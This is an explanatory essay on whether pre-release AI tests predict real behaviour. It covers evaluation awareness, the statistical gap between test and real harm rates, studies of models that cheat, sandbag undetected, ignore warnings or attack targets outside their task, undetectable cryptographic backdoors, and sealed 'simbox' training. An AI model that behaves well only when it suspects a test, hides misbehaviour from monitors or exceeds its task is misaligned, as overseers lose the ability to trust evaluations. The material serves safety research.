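Doubling is an assumption, and in many processes errors grow more slowly or shrink. If each step added one percentage point instead, the error would take 100 steps to pass 100%. A simulated warehouse may contain 1% too many boxes, but if its staff count the boxes every month and order accordingly, the error disappears at the next count. Errors tend to grow where people copy one another, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal gives other customers a reason to withdraw.

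Engineers can check how much small errors in a simulation's starting values matter by running it many times with slightly different values. If the results spread out, engineers can't trust any single run or tell which is closest to what will happen. If the results stay close together, small starting errors don't matter much, but every run can still be wrong if the simulation leaves out something important, such as the regulator.

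### From a record of acts to a judgement of harm

Even if the simulated tools behaved exactly like the real ones, they would show the engineers only what the agent does, not all the effects of its actions. Suppose the agent emails a manager to say that a supplier's invoices look irregular, and the company drops the supplier. A record of the email wouldn't show whether the supplier had been cheating or whether it will survive losing the customer. To find out, the engineers would also have to simulate the supplier, its staff and its other customers.

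They would then have to decide which of these consequences count as harm. The Harm procedure of Alfonseca and colleagues returns TRUE if a run is "harmful to humans", but its description does not define the phrase. Even success at a customer-service task is hard to define with a fixed rule. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, an automatic check compared the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Neither the check nor the human judgment can be assumed right, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

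Whether the agent does harm also depends on what it is compared with. If it introduces two security flaws in every 1,000 changes to the code, it does more harm than making no changes but less than a programmer who introduces five. The engineers can simulate the same month with the agent, with the programmer and with neither. Somebody still has to decide which comparison to base the release decision on, and whether faster repairs for 10,000 customers make up for wrongly closing the accounts of three others.

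## AI systems that can tell a test from real use

Engineers can copy the coding agent exactly, but the copy will act like the original only to the extent that it receives the same input. In a test, the agent reads about invented customers and gets replies from simulated colleagues. If it behaves better or worse because this input looks like a test, the forecast of its behavior after release will be wrong, even if the test was recorded accurately.

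### How far apart two harm rates can be

The total variation distance measures how much two sources of input differ. Suppose each possible input x occurs with probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) in the test. The distance is half the sum of the differences:

```
TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|
```

The distance between test inputs and real inputs is 0 if every input is equally likely in testing and in real use, and 1 if no input can occur in both. It equals the largest difference, across all yes-or-no questions about the input, in how often the answer is yes. If 30% of real tasks arrive on a Monday but 10% of test tasks do, the distance is at least 0.2, and it may be larger because another question may have a larger difference.

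Let h(x) be the probability that the program does harm when it receives x. The harm rate is Σ P(x)h(x) in real use and Σ Q(x)h(x) in the test, and the two obey this limit:

```
|harm rate in real use − harm rate in test| ≤ TV(P, Q)
```

The gap is largest if the program always does harm on inputs that are more common in real use than in testing, and never on any others. It then equals the total variation distance, which is the total excess probability of those inputs. An agent's actions affect its later inputs, so for an agent, x has to stand for the complete record of a run, including the agent's own commands.

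Suppose one real task in 1,000 involves an email from a bank, no test task does, and the other tasks occur in the same relative proportions in both. Bank emails have a probability of 0.001 in real use and 0 in the test, while the other tasks together have 0.999 and 1. The total variation distance between real use and the test is therefore ½ × (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.001, or 0.1%. An agent that does harm whenever it receives a bank email, and only then, will pass every test but do harm in one real task in 1,000. After a million test runs without harm, the engineers can be 95% confident that the harm rate under test conditions is below 0.0003%. Adding the distance gives an upper limit of 0.1003% for real use, and more tests of the same kind can't bring that limit below 0.1%.

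Actual test environments differ from real use by far more than this. If no invented customer shares a name with a real one, no record containing a customer's name can occur in both places. The distance is then close to 1, and the limit allows almost any difference. This usually matters little, because most programs treat all names the same way, but it matters a great deal for a system that recognises tests and behaves well only in them. Such a system comes close to the worst case.

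### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Suppose the agent opens a configuration file in the copied repository and finds the password "example123". If asked, it might correctly answer that this is probably a test. It might also write this suspicion in its reasoning unprompted. And it might leave the password alone because of the suspicion, although it would have used a real password.

A model that could recognise a test may never consider, during a task, whether it is being tested. A model may also say it suspects a test but behave as it would have anyway, or it may change its behaviour without writing down why. A stated suspicion can also be wrong, as when one of Anthropic's models mistook real systems for simulated ones.

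Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests and its stated awareness of being tested. They also measured metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. In an example from OpenAI, a model asked to falsify a log considers whether the scoring program looks for certain keywords, and calls its situation both an evaluation and a training environment.

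To measure recognition, the team gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the complete record of each run and asked it to label the run as a test or real use. For the other two measures, monitoring models read GPT-5.2's written reasoning.

| GPT-5.2 | Tests of alignment | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the run a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that someone is testing its alignment | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
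| Model reasons about oversight | 61.87–76.03% | 0.12% |

The detector did just as well on tests of ability, such as programming tasks and competition mathematics. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real conversations came mostly from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

The detector gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a run is a test, so its results set a minimum for the total variation distance between test runs and real ones, here 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.935. A model that acted on this difference could therefore do harm in none of the test runs and in over 90% of real ones. Nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5.2 does this, but the tests don't resemble real use closely enough to rule it out.

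Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones. On all three measures, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations, so the detector labelled at most about 14% of the replays as tests. This doesn't prove that replays closely resemble real use, because a better detector might detect differences that GPT-5.2 misses, and GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, not another model's. Still, when the team used GPT-5.4 to continue GPT-5.2's conversations, they forecast that in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies the new model would say it was being tested, and the real rate was 2.2.

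### Rising rates in newer models

Other developers' models can also recognize tests, including tests that OpenAI didn't design. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, who collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, ranging from simple chats to agents using tools. They found that leading models were good at telling tests from real conversations.

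In tests designed to tempt AI models into misbehaving, the models now often state that they are being tested. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures come from Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days, and OpenAI published them in its safety report. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of Astra's direct predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison is with GPT-5.5.

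Apollo's six environments gave models opportunities to deceive or sabotage, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they make the other results hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra may have falsified data less often because it is much more honest or because it recognised the test more often. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given its awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

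Replays of agents' work are also easier to recognise than replays of chats. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, giving Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation.

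In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI reports still more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. He expects future versions always to be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course, but two models are too few to establish that. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes a general trend. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company finds that each generation recognises tests more easily, from inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data or obstacles that look planted. A new generation may therefore recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous one.

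Anthropic checks whether its models recognize a test without saying so. In its audits, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal calculations, and a second model scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the calculations connect awareness of a test to a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct the audit's results.

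### Which way awareness changes behaviour

A correction would need two quantities. Suppose, for simplicity, that the harm rate depends only on whether the model treats a run as a test. Let a be the share of test runs that it treats as tests, and b the share of real runs. Let h_T be its harm rate when it treats a run as a test, and h_R its rate otherwise. Then:

```
harm rate in test − harm rate in real use = (a − b) × (h_T − h_R)
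```

Say the coding agent treats 80% of test runs and 10% of real runs as tests. It deletes the failing checks in 1% of the runs it treats as tests and in 5% of the others. The engineers will measure a harm rate of 1.8%, but the rate in real use will be 4.6%.

Evaluators might try to avoid the error by discarding every run in which the agent says it is in a test. When OpenAI excluded replayed coding tasks in which either model stated such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though unstated awareness still might. If the coding agent states its awareness only half the time, discarding those runs raises the measured harm rate from 1.8% to just 2.3%, because the agent silently treats two-thirds of the remaining runs as tests.

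A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested cause no error in the prediction if it suspects a test equally often in testing and in real use, or if it behaves the same either way. Anthropic aims for the second condition in its written principles for Claude. Under these principles, Claude may point out that it may be in a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. To find out whether a model's behaviour depends on this belief, researchers have to change the belief and keep the rest of the test the same.

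Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test led to more covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it led to less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The models were also told about the test, and they may behave differently when they only suspect one.

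In the largest comparison with real use, AI models behaved worse in the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested whether six models respected a warning or restriction that they met during a task, and compared the results with similar situations from real use. All six models respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models stated that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

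The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, it respected the warning only 22.8% of the time, probably because a model that takes a warning for an attacker's trick has reason to ignore it.

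These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour, since harder tasks might cause both wrong guesses and failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Results improved substantially when the models were told the right objective and worsened substantially when they were told the wrong one. The test situations only approximately matched the real ones, so the size of the gap is less certain than the effect of naming an objective.

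In a similar test by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates may be higher than in real use. The comparison between the models is also uncertain, because one may be better at guessing what the test is for.

A model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing in the test is real. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models made up every tool's reply. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task, for example by offering malicious code to a simulated software project under a false identity. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the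 simulation.

AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced what Astra did. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its targets are imaginary, the 12% rate is much weaker evidence of danger. But a model that follows this rule is safe only if it never mistakes a real target for an imaginary one.

Engineers can't apply one standard correction, such as doubling, to all harm rates from tests that a model can recognise, because they would have to raise the rate for Fable 5.2 and lower it for the six models in the warnings test.

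### Behaviour that no outside test can find

All these experiments rely on models revealing something, either in their reasoning or through a change in behaviour that researchers can provoke. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that passing an audit shows little if a model can both notice the audit and conceal its misbehaviour. It suggests measuring these abilities separately to decide how much to trust an audit's result.

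When OpenAI's researchers told its model Astra to do badly on purpose in tests of ability, it seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to catch this. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this without being told to. Even so, a record of Astra's reasoning that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than it would be for a model without this ability.

Cryptography can hide behaviour that better monitoring of this kind won't find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, shows that whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient outside test will detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions. One method uses digital signatures, short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester without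 the key would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual, and ordinary electronic signatures rely on the assumption that nobody can do that in a reasonable time.

The result applies to efficient tests from outside the model. A tester with unlimited time could try every input, and an engineer could read an ordinary program's code and find the part that checks signatures. Such a check is much harder to find among a model's billions of numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some simple kinds of model, even full access to the numbers doesn't help.

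This is like the bank email example, except that someone chooses the missing input on purpose. The model doesn't need to recognise a test, because the key holder waits until after release to send the signed message. The result concerns what a malicious trainer could build and isn't evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. It gives the company with the coding agent reason to care who trained the model and who could have tampered with the training, and to keep the network filter in place after release.

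### Keeping the system ignorant

Another approach is to keep the system from learning that anything exists outside the test. Jacob Cannell proposed this in 2022 under the name "simboxes". AI systems would develop in closed virtual worlds that contain no computers and no information about the real world. With no concept of a simulation, they would have no reason to behave well for an observer's sake, and people could watch how they treat one another. Chalmers also wanted to keep outside information from reaching a simulated system, but Cannell's purpose is more specific.

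In the formula above, a would be zero, so a simbox would remove this source of error during the test. But as with Chalmers's barrier, developers couldn't use a simbox for a language model that has already learned from human writing. They would have to start again with a new system.

The main objection is that nobody wants to release a system trained in this way. To repair a payment module, R would have to learn a human language, programming and what a computer is, all of which the simbox is designed to withhold. Learning them would change R's weights, so the company would be releasing a version of R that it had not tested.

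A defender of simboxes can reply that the test assesses a training method, which the developer can reuse outside the simbox. If 1,000 systems trained by one method all treat others well, this is useful evidence about the method under those conditions. But those systems knew nothing of the outside world, and a system trained for use outside the simbox will. A method that produces a kind system in a simulated village without computers may produce a very different one when it is applied to the contents of the internet.

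Teaching a finished system about the outside world carries its own risk. The system would learn that everything it had experienced took place in a simulation, and it could reasonably suspect that the company's real network was a simulation too. It might then always behave as if someone were watching, or it might equally decide that the customers were imaginary and that deleting their records would hurt nobody.

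A more modest version, possible with existing models, is to leave the agent its knowledge of the world and hide only the fact that a particular run is a test. The company can replace "example123" with a password that looks real but opens nothing, and give the invented customers ordinary purchase histories. To find any remaining signs of a test, it can use a judge like the one OpenAI used for its simulated tools, as long as the judge is at least as good at spotting tests as the agent is. For Astra's coding tasks the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have missed signs that Astra noticed.
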